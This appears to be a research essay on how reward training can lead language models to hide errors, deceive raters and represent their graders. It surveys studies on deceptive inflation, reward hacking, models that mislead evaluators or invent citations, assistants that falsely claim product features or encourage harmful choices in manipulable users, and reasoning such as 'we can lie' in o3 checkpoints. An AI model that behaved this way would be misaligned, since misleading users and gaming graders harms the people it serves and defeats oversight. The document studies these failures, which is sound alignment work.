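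Small changes in approval can therefore determine whether training reduces or increases hidden errors. If raters approved the covertly wrong answer 70% of the time instead of 80%, training would reduce hidden errors on the answerable question from 20% to 15% of answers, though they would still make up 83% of the remaining errors. If a slick argument raised that answer's approval to 95%, above the correct answer's 90%, hidden errors would grow to 32%. The correct answer would still gain at first, reaching 66%, but with a weak enough penalty the covertly wrong answer would eventually overtake it.

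Shapira and colleagues stress that optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating it. The effect also depends on the starting policy. If training only multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, it can shift little when the policy is almost certain of its answer, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. In a real network, however, all answers share the same weights, so an update on one question can change the answers to others, including to answers the network had practically never given before.

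Selection can hide errors even without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, which Shapira and colleagues also analyse, the policy writes N answers and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose the reward model always scores the correct answer 0.9, the covertly wrong one 0.8 and the visibly wrong one 0.2. With four attempts at the answerable question, the user gets a wrong answer only if all four are wrong, which happens 6.25% of the time. The error is visible only if all four are visibly wrong, which happens 0.81% of the time. So 87% of the errors that reach the user are hidden, and the figure is the same for the question beyond the policy's ability. The policy's weights are unchanged, so it cannot have learned anything about the grader from this selection.

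This agrees with Wang and Huang's claim that their result about neglected quality holds whichever method developers use to align a model. A biased score skews the output in much the same way whether developers use it to update the model through gradients or to filter its final outputs.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

So far the approval rates have been assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives something like them from what a human evaluator can observe. In one of its examples, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. An evaluator who finds no message about a package has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

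Suppose, for illustration, that a failure with a visible error message is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the package 0. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will value silence at −1.2, which is higher than −5, so feedback favours hiding the error. Feedback would stop favouring this only if the evaluator thought the chance was above five in six. In Lang and colleagues' small simulations, the trained agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

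They call this failure deceptive inflation, and they call a second failure overjustification. They define both by comparison with the policy that is truly best for the user. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates its results by more on average and its results also look better. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates its results by less, but the results are actually worse. For example, an assistant is overjustifying if it prints a long log the user does not want, just to prove that an installation worked.

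Their main theorem is that a policy which looks best to the evaluator, but is not truly best, must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly best policy that does not look best. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the truly best policy. The error is called deceptive inflation when the policy has a larger overestimate and a higher apparent value, and overjustification when it has a smaller underestimate and a lower true value.

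For their theorem, Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observations and that the evaluator forms beliefs in the same way throughout. They also assume that the better one outcome seems than another, the more likely evaluators are to choose it, and that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from and finds the policy that looks best. If the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average, much as an auditor who knew a manager's usual overstatement could subtract it.

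The definition of deceptive inflation requires less than the word "deceptive" suggests. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that they deliberately chose a definition that does not depend on the agent's internal processes. It covers a robot that learns by trial and error to leave people with worse beliefs, whether or not the robot can model those beliefs. Lang and colleagues assume that the policy observes everything that happens, including whether an installation failed, but not that it represents the evaluator. A proof of deceptive inflation therefore does not rule out that training selected the behavior without the policy representing the evaluator, whereas deception in Ward and colleagues' sense requires intention.

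Whether a policy shows deceptive inflation depends heavily on the reference policy it is compared with. Emmons said that the team had considered letting readers choose any reference, but decided that this gave too much power to change what the definition meant. For separating pruning from adding, a useful reference is the starting checkpoint, the saved copy of the model from just before reward training. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and approval is the rater's estimate, then training reduces the average overestimate on the answerable question from 0.22 to 0.17, so there is no deceptive inflation relative to the checkpoint. On the question beyond the policy's ability, the overestimate grows from 0.44 to 0.73 and the answers look better, so there is deceptive inflation. The theorem doesn't apply to this use of the definition, because its proof needs a reference that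 is truly best.

### Why a reward is not a bonus

A bonus influences a manager who expects to receive it, so if the board cancels the bonus plan in early December, the manager loses that reason to lower the bad-debt estimate before the year ends. A training reward changes a policy's weights after the policy has answered, and the weights stay as they are when developers finish training and stop calculating rewards. The policy in the example therefore continues to give covertly wrong answers 21% of the time.

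The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that many people had confused reward with what a trained policy aims for. Reward changes a policy by strengthening whatever led to the reward. The definition of reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether the policy will come to value reward itself. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim in life.

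Turner's follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, distinguishes two behaviors that researchers call reward hacking. A system might try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. Or it might find an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner argues that nearly all observed cases are the second kind, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That result is evidence only about tampering, because a policy could leave the reward function alone and still choose its words according to what a rater will approve. Turner also acknowledges that researchers lack a reliable way to test why a model acted as it did.

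Turner's argument shows that one reason for believing trained policies seek approval is bad, but it does not show that they don't seek it. Selection favours whatever scores well, and modelling the grader may be a good way to score well. A simple update rule can also produce a network that plans, so we can infer little about the network from the simplicity of the rule. Turner has moved some way towards this view. The original essay assumed that a system early in training would know nothing about reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A commenter on the follow-up suggested that current models are already close to wanting to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

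*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can promote a whole pattern of behaviour. The researchers taught a small language model to act as either of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt was labelled A and refused to answer if it was labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model acted as each about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model acted as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

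Training had never rewarded refusals, but they spread because they belonged to the same pattern as the answers that did earn reward. Similarly, if a model sometimes reaches an answer by reasoning about the rater, and those answers score better, training could reinforce that reasoning and extend it to situations that training never covered. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in their two characters, so the experiment shows that such selection can happen, but not how often ordinary training has such patterns to select from.

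They also prove two results about an idealised mixture of fixed strategies. Strategies that earn less reward than the best one eventually disappear, and among equally good strategies, those that start out more common pull further ahead. So if a plain habit of making hidden errors earns exactly as much reward as a strategy of modelling the rater, the reward favours neither, and whichever was more common at the start pulls further ahead.

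A policy can earn more reward by modelling the rater when raters differ and the prompt gives a clue about who will judge. Suppose half the raters are hurried and half are careful. The habit earns 0.8 from hurried raters and 0.3 from careful ones, averaging 0.55. A strategy that adapts to the rater earns 0.8 and 0.6, averaging 0.70. If the adaptive strategy starts at 5% of the mixture, applying the penalised formula to the two strategies raises its share to only 9% at a penalty weight of 0.25, but to 51% at 0.05. Without a clue in the prompt, the strategy loses its advantage. Researchers can investigate whether real training produces such strategies by looking for representations of the rater inside trained models.

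### Selection among people

Scientists may be a closer human parallel to this kind of training than managers. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats or responds to incentives. Each lab has an effort level from 1 to 100, and more effort reduces false positives but slows the lab down. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and only one new hypothesis in ten is true.

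At each time step, an old lab closes and a lab with a successful publication record founds a new one. The new lab inherits its founder's methods, with occasional small random changes. All labs initially detect 80% of true effects and have an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. The model's formulas show how output changes as effort falls, before any lab tries to replicate earlier work.

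| Effort | Chance of starting a study per step | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A lab with the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one, so its methods spread. In the simulations, effort fell towards the minimum. No lab in the model changes its own methods, so the decline comes entirely from which labs get copied.

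Replication by other labs slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it, even though a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the payoff it had received for publishing it. The most successful labs were careless ones that had escaped detection by luck. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues independently rebuilt the model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) and found a coding error in the runs where labs' tendency to replicate could evolve. With the error fixed, replication first spread to nearly all studies, because low-effort replications were easy to publish, and then declined as low-effort new research began to bring higher payoffs. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath's correction (2023) leaves the original conclusions in place.

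The parallel with the three-answer example is close. Publication corresponds to approval, copying a lab's methods to raising a logit, and a false positive to a hidden error, because reviewers find it hard to recognise. Low effort increases the number of false positives as well as changing their share. The careful lab publishes about 3 false papers per 100 steps and the careless one 60. However, new labs can drift to levels of effort that no lab had before, whereas the simple update rule only reweights answers the policy already gives.

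The model shows that selection could be enough, but real scientists may also cut corners on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences. Power to detect small effects averaged only 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite repeated calls for larger studies. Selection would explain this, but so would researchers deliberately choosing small studies to advance their careers. Smaldino and McElreath think both probably contribute, but that the available evidence cannot show how much each does.

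Accounting has the same ambiguity, as when a finance department repeats whatever the auditors accepted last year. But a researcher can ask a scientist or a CFO why they did it, and some answers in Graham and colleagues' interviews mentioned auditors. If a policy was formed only by selection, its training history explains its behavior, and the policy may contain no record of that history.

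## Experiments on models trained for approval

The three-answer example used invented approval rates. Wen and colleagues measured real ones by paying people to judge a model's output before and after reward training. People accepted more wrong answers after training, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. A later re-examination of the study's code showed that, on one of the two tasks, the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

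### What the evaluators accepted

One task was programming, with the two-test grader described earlier. The other was answering questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each question, the policy had to choose between two answers and write an argument for its choice.

Correctness, the evaluators' verdicts and the training reward were again three different things. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to predict people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' replies.

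The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork to judge the reading answers. Each person had the passage on screen and three minutes per answer. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

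| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong about a choice between two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

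Evaluators spent the full three minutes on answers in the reading experiments both before and after the policy was trained, and slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people.

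Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the output for 160 of the original 250 questions. These models became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imitation rewards. This suggests that flaws in the training reward, rather than reward training itself, caused the effect. On the reading questions, though, acceptance rose less partly because the correctness reward did not depend on the arguments, which stayed unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "unsure".

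### How wrong programs passed

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the policy had never encountered those tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier policy's program.

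The evaluators' tests, like the grader's, were mostly simple, so a program that works on easy inputs will tend to pass both sets. The policy need not have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, as Wen and colleagues suggest it may have. The training reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators, while correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts.

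Evaluators also looked for familiar kinds of mistake. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to a whole queue of customers. The evaluator spotted a line in the earlier policy's program that referred to the previous two customers without checking that they existed. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests that the evaluator then wrote.

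The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated loops and branches and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers divide a task. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on tests, which these programs often passed.

The grader in training ran the programs but did not read them, so a confusing program received the same reward as a clear one with the same results. Training therefore cannot have favoured obscure programs for confusing people. In this respect such programs differ from a needlessly complicated transaction that a manager uses to hide a loss, although the two might look much the same from outside.

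### A detector that found nothing

Wen and colleagues also examined the trained policy's internal activity. They started from a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The method uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded this activity for two short texts, one in which an AI says it is helpful and one in which it says it is not. They subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction, and the probe scored each program by how far the model's activity lay along it.

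The probe scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, on a measure of how reliably it ranks bad cases above good ones, where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but their probe did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

If the hidden errors are ordinary mistakes that survived grading, nothing inside the policy needs to mark them, and the probe would fail in this way. The result therefore fits the explanation that the policy represents no intent to mislead, but it also fits others. The sleeper agent has something like a switch that is on only when it writes flawed programs, and the probe may have detected that switch. A policy that shaped all its programs to please a rater, whether or not they were correct, would have no such switch. A probe used to separate its wrong programs from its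 right ones could miss a representation of the rater that was active for both.

The probe may also have been built to detect the wrong signal. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets the result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, not as evidence that the model lacks a relevant internal signal. Even a successful probe would not have shown that the policy used the information. Newer studies of activations address more directly whether it does.

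### The missing story

On 1 December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a re-examination of the experiments, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* When they reran the reading task, their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

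The code contained a possible explanation. During training, the policy received only the opening of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them did not. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the passage, so it could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded.

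Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts, partly so that the policy would reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

The full passages account for most of the gain in accuracy, but perhaps not for why accuracy stopped falling as the reward rose. When the researchers kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance but still did not fall with higher rewards. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, so either could explain this change.

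The rerun also included no human study, which leaves the main finding partly untested. Wen and colleagues had measured how many wrong answers people accept, and accuracy does not measure that. If a policy is right 72% of the time, the rerun does not show how many of the remaining 28% of answers a rater would wrongly accept. In the three-answer example, total errors fell by more than half while the share of errors that were hidden more than doubled.

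The rerun covered only one of the three experiments. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people struggle to read. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the reading results, but it also needs a rerun.

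According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the original researchers limited the reward model's information by design, because real evaluators have limited information too. A person with a few minutes cannot check every argument against a long article, so a reward model without the article simulates that person's situation. The original researchers also said that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not explain these choices, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

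The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model's limits, but it does not justify withholding the passage from the policy. To reproduce the relationship between manager and auditor, the experiment would need a policy that had the whole passage and a grader that could not check it, but here neither the policy nor the grader had enough of the passage.

In earnings management, a manager who has seen the customer files expects to lose 5 but records an expected loss of 2. The reading policy usually had no such knowledge to conceal, because it could not work out which answer was right. The reward model could not tell either, so training could do little except improve the arguments. The policy was more like an employee who has to defend an estimate without ever seeing the accounts. It did invent evidence, which is a fault whichever answer was right, but it had already done so before reward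 training. After training, evaluators found the invented evidence more convincing.

### Later experiments with other graders

Several experiments from 2026 use AI systems as graders or listeners. They cannot show what a person would miss, but they avoid some of the problems with the reading task.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models were trained on problems with numerical answers. They were rewarded either for the approval of a larger model acting as judge or, as a control, for correct answers. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters showed no gain in accuracy on its most likely answers when rewarded for approval, but gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correctness. It was therefore capable of improving, but the judge's reward failed to make it do so. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters made no detectable gain under either reward, so its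 lack of progress cannot be attributed to the judge's reward. The judge accepted one answer in which the 1.5-billion-parameter policy set out its working fluently but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) counts the wrong answers that models learn in training because an AI judge rewards them. At the judges' default acceptance threshold, models learned 7 to 19 such answers per 100 training questions. This directly supports the claim that optimization can add new errors as well as leave old ones in place.

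Rewarding persuasion has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the reward depended only on how far a policy changed a receiver's belief. Training against a stubborn receiver raised the belief change from 0.37 to 0.86 for one model, and the number of fabricated claims rose substantially. After 100 training steps, the rate of false information was 0.73 for a policy trained against a neutral receiver and nearly 1.0 for one trained against a stubborn receiver. These rates come from separate training runs, so the difference does not show that a policy adapts to a difficult audience. Each run could have selected whatever worked on its own receiver, without either policy distinguishing between the two kinds of receiver.

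Ordinary released models also show a large change. Naboulsi asked 12 openly available models and checkpoints 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with obscure ones and some with none. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in models without post-training to 56.7% in models with it. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. The models were therefore less selective than a manager who picks the safest account to misstate. However, the study did not vary the reward, and models that had only learned to follow instructions might also supply a citation whenever asked.

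### When the policy had the facts

Other experiments do give the policy information that the rater lacks. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's features. A larger language model played the shopper, who could see at most the price and had to ask about everything else. The shopper chose a product and rated the assistant before learning whether the product met its needs. As training went on, ratings rose and the shopper's real benefit fell. In one example, a trained assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

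The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two of their trained assistants. People who used the one trained on immediate ratings rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, but 2.65 after they learned what they had bought. Among these people, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% of those who used the assistant trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Nobody in this study used the assistant as it was before reward training, so the evidence that training made things worse comes from the simulated shoppers.

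In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about the feature the shopper wanted. They recorded how often it said that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
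| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's behavior in the last row is closer to the manager's than anything in the reading experiment, because the assistant was given the true answer and usually stated the opposite. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and used the probability of each answer to estimate what it believed. These estimates stayed fairly accurate after training, but the model's claims to shoppers depended on them much less than before.

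Having access to the truth does not mean that the assistant consulted it and decided to say something else. Training may have produced a habit of saying yes to whatever feature the shopper mentions, in which case the assistant largely ignores the product table. The multiple-choice test shows that the assistant can report the fact when asked, but not that the fact affected its sales talk. The table must have had some influence, since false claims were less common when it contradicted them than when it had no information on the feature. The shopper could not check the claim in either case, so this difference reflects what the assistant knew rather than how easily it could be caught.

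Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behaviour in a booking assistant. The booking software returned an error that the assistant could see but the simulated user could not. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

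### Users who can be manipulated

The result most like a manager's behavior comes from another experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which simulated users discussed personal problems with a chatbot playing a therapist. Most users gave good feedback for sound advice. A minority, whom the researchers call gameable, gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The prompt described each user's character in a way that implied that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist and that the others were independent.

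Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving other users appropriate advice. Given two nearly identical prompts that differed only in the user's character, one policy encouraged only the gameable user, whereas a policy that had simply become more agreeable would have encouraged both.

The policy must therefore use some information about the kind of user to choose its reply, which the experiments on reading and programs did not show. But that information need not represent the user as someone whose approval counts. Training could have linked certain descriptions to certain replies, much as it could favour a strategy that adapts to hurried and careful raters when the prompt contains a clue. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that gameable users were gullible. Any consistent difference in the text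 seems to have been enough, so the policy did not need to understand why these users were easy to please.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the description of a gullible user but adding that a strict supervisor will rate the conversation. A policy that represents the source of approval should then give better advice, at least if it treats the statement as true. If the policy has only learned which replies go with which descriptions, its advice should stay the same, unless mentioning a supervisor triggers some other learned response.

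Williams and colleagues examined what their models wrote when given a hidden space to reason before replying. The models were often willing to manipulate the user, but they almost always justified it as for the user's own good and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. The models also had not written out any reasoning during training, so they may have made up the explanations to fit replies that training had already made likely.

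All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues point out that the usual training on paid raters differs from this setting because the model generally has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. The exception is when raters chat with the model themselves and reveal something about who they are. The reading questions and programming problems contained no such clues, so the policies trained on them could not single out the easier evaluators.

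## Whether trained policies represent their graders

Research published in 2026 shows that some trained models, on some tasks, have a counterpart to a manager's knowledge of the auditors. The natural objection to the analogy had been that trained policies have no such counterpart, since training can produce hidden errors by selection alone. Wen and colleagues' probe provided no evidence against that objection. In the 2026 work, researchers read what models wrote before answering, decoded parts of their internal activity, and changed what they believed about their graders to see whether their behaviour changed too. These methods differ considerably in how much they can prove.

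### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this text during the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Their checkpoints come from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for what they call metagaming, which is when a model reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of it.

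Metagaming became more common as training went on, both in tests of honesty and similar conduct and in tests of hard engineering work. Remarks that the task looks like a test of alignment, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the conduct tests, although this stage of training included no such tests. They stayed at zero in the engineering tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase in metagaming. In one test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also began to search its working environment for a grading program it assumed was there.

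A few of these passages resemble a manager's thoughts before an audit. In one test, the model fills in a survey privately and must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which may deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. A late checkpoint wrote "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", then considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers, much as a manager compares the gain from misreporting with the chance of detection.

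But such reasoning is a poor guide to what the model does next. In the same survey test, reasoning about oversight became much more common during training, while the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no clear net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that one cannot read the reason for a misaligned action directly from the text before it.

The model's remarks about being evaluated depend on its incentives, so they are more than a verbal habit. In another test, the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above some threshold, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. The remarks increased significantly over training in this version, but not in one where a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. The effect of this reasoning on the model's final action is unclear.

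The absence of writing about a grader is also weak evidence that a policy doesn't represent it. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned not to write about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran tests designed to tempt two of the o3 checkpoints to please a grader. The models took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but wrote about the grader in only 30–32%.

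Newer models may make the problem worse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Even when a model gives reasons, they can depend on what it learned before the training under study. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, started with gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They trained versions of it to follow a short constitution, with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded both these character-trained models and the original model for breaking the rule about harm by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

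Character training slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not prevent it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, and the model without character training to 82%. After 120 steps the rates were about the same, but the reasoning differed. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The other model, which had the same rule-breaking training, argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. It often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

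The reward was the same and the models' conduct ended up nearly the same, so the reward alone cannot explain why their reasons differed. A model that has learned rules has something to explain away when it breaks them. Khursheed and colleagues also reminded the character-trained models of their constitution, but harmful answers remained far more common than before. The models still discussed the rules in their reasoning, but the rules had lost most of their influence on the answers. CFOs can be in a similar position when they tell an interviewer that every company manages earnings.

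When a model writes in its reasoning that nobody can check an answer, it can evidently represent that weakness in the grading. The written reasoning doesn't establish whether this representation guides the output, so researchers have to intervene to find out.

### Internal activations

Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote about graders even when the task didn't mention one. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a user wanted help scheduling a social media post with the hashtags kept out of the main text, and the model listed what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic found no clear cases of such open speculation in the final model, but it also checked whether the model was aware of graders without writing about them.

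A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token it reads or writes. Anthropic uses a second system, a natural language autoencoder, to turn activations into short text descriptions. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes (single attempts at a task) and decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each. A Claude model then judged whether any description reflected reasoning about a grader or a marking scheme.

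In about 5% of episodes, the decoded activations showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned. Anthropic separately found that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including some where the prompt mentioned grading.

Neither figure is precise. A natural language autoencoder can hallucinate, and the Claude model that judges the descriptions can be wrong. But the method may also miss a good deal, because 50 tokens are a small part of most episodes. The 5% is also an average over training and may not describe the model that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls the findings preliminary, and they show only that some activity associated with graders is present. The model might register that a grader exists only as a background fact.

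Anthropic has also tested whether such activity has any effect. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes experiments on a different version of that model, using the coding tasks it trained on. Anthropic had sorted these tasks by how easily a model could exploit the AI system that graded them. Awareness of the grader was more common in the high-risk tasks, and signs of exploiting it appeared almost only there. Most of the awareness was passive. Both the decoded activations and a separate monitor that read only the model's written reasoning showed awareness growing over training in the high-risk tasks.

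To test for an effect on behaviour, the researchers first needed a direction in the model's activations to represent the grader. They got one by comparing the activations at the end of two versions of a sentence. One read "The Assistant is writing code:", and the other added that the assistant was in training and that someone would grade the code. They made two more directions from sentences about exploiting an AI judge. They then suppressed each direction while the model worked, weakly enough that the quality of its writing barely changed.

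The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, praised its own conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward it earned for its behaviour also fell, most of all when researchers suppressed the most specific of the three directions. Training had evidently rewarded these habits, and an internal state associated with the grader helped to produce them.

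This fits the definition of represented intent better than anything in the experiments on reading and programming. But the direction may represent more than the grader, because it includes any other difference between a sentence about graded code and one about code in general. Its effects were also mainly on style. Anthropic saw little change in the overall content of the solutions, though it did not measure other effects systematically. An employee who keeps unusually tidy files because the auditors like them also has the auditors in mind, but has not misstated anything.

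Awareness of the grader was low in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. This might mean that the representation fades when nobody is grading, and that the habits fade with it. Other features of the training tasks must also have triggered the habits, because when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the habits and the reward declined while awareness of the grader fell only modestly.

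Awareness may make a model more willing to game the success criteria. Anthropic says the controlled test would be to strengthen the representation and see whether the model then exploits its graders more, but it did not run that test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, which falls short of direct evidence of reward-seeking, the degree to which a policy's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition leaves open why the policy follows the grader. It might do so to gain approval or to protect some other aim, much as a manager may care about a profit target to earn a bonus or to keep a job.

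Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary behaviour. Suppose one policy does what its developers intend and another does whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both policies give the same answers. To distinguish them, researchers need cases where the grader's rewards differ from the developers' intentions, and the policy has to believe that they differ.

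The obvious way to test whether a policy represents its grader is to describe the grader in the prompt, and sometimes this works. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. But a capable model may disbelieve what the prompt says about the grader, or recognize the situation as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5 did the latter in another example, submitting code in the style the user preferred. That choice could come from loyalty to the user or from a guess about who was really grading.

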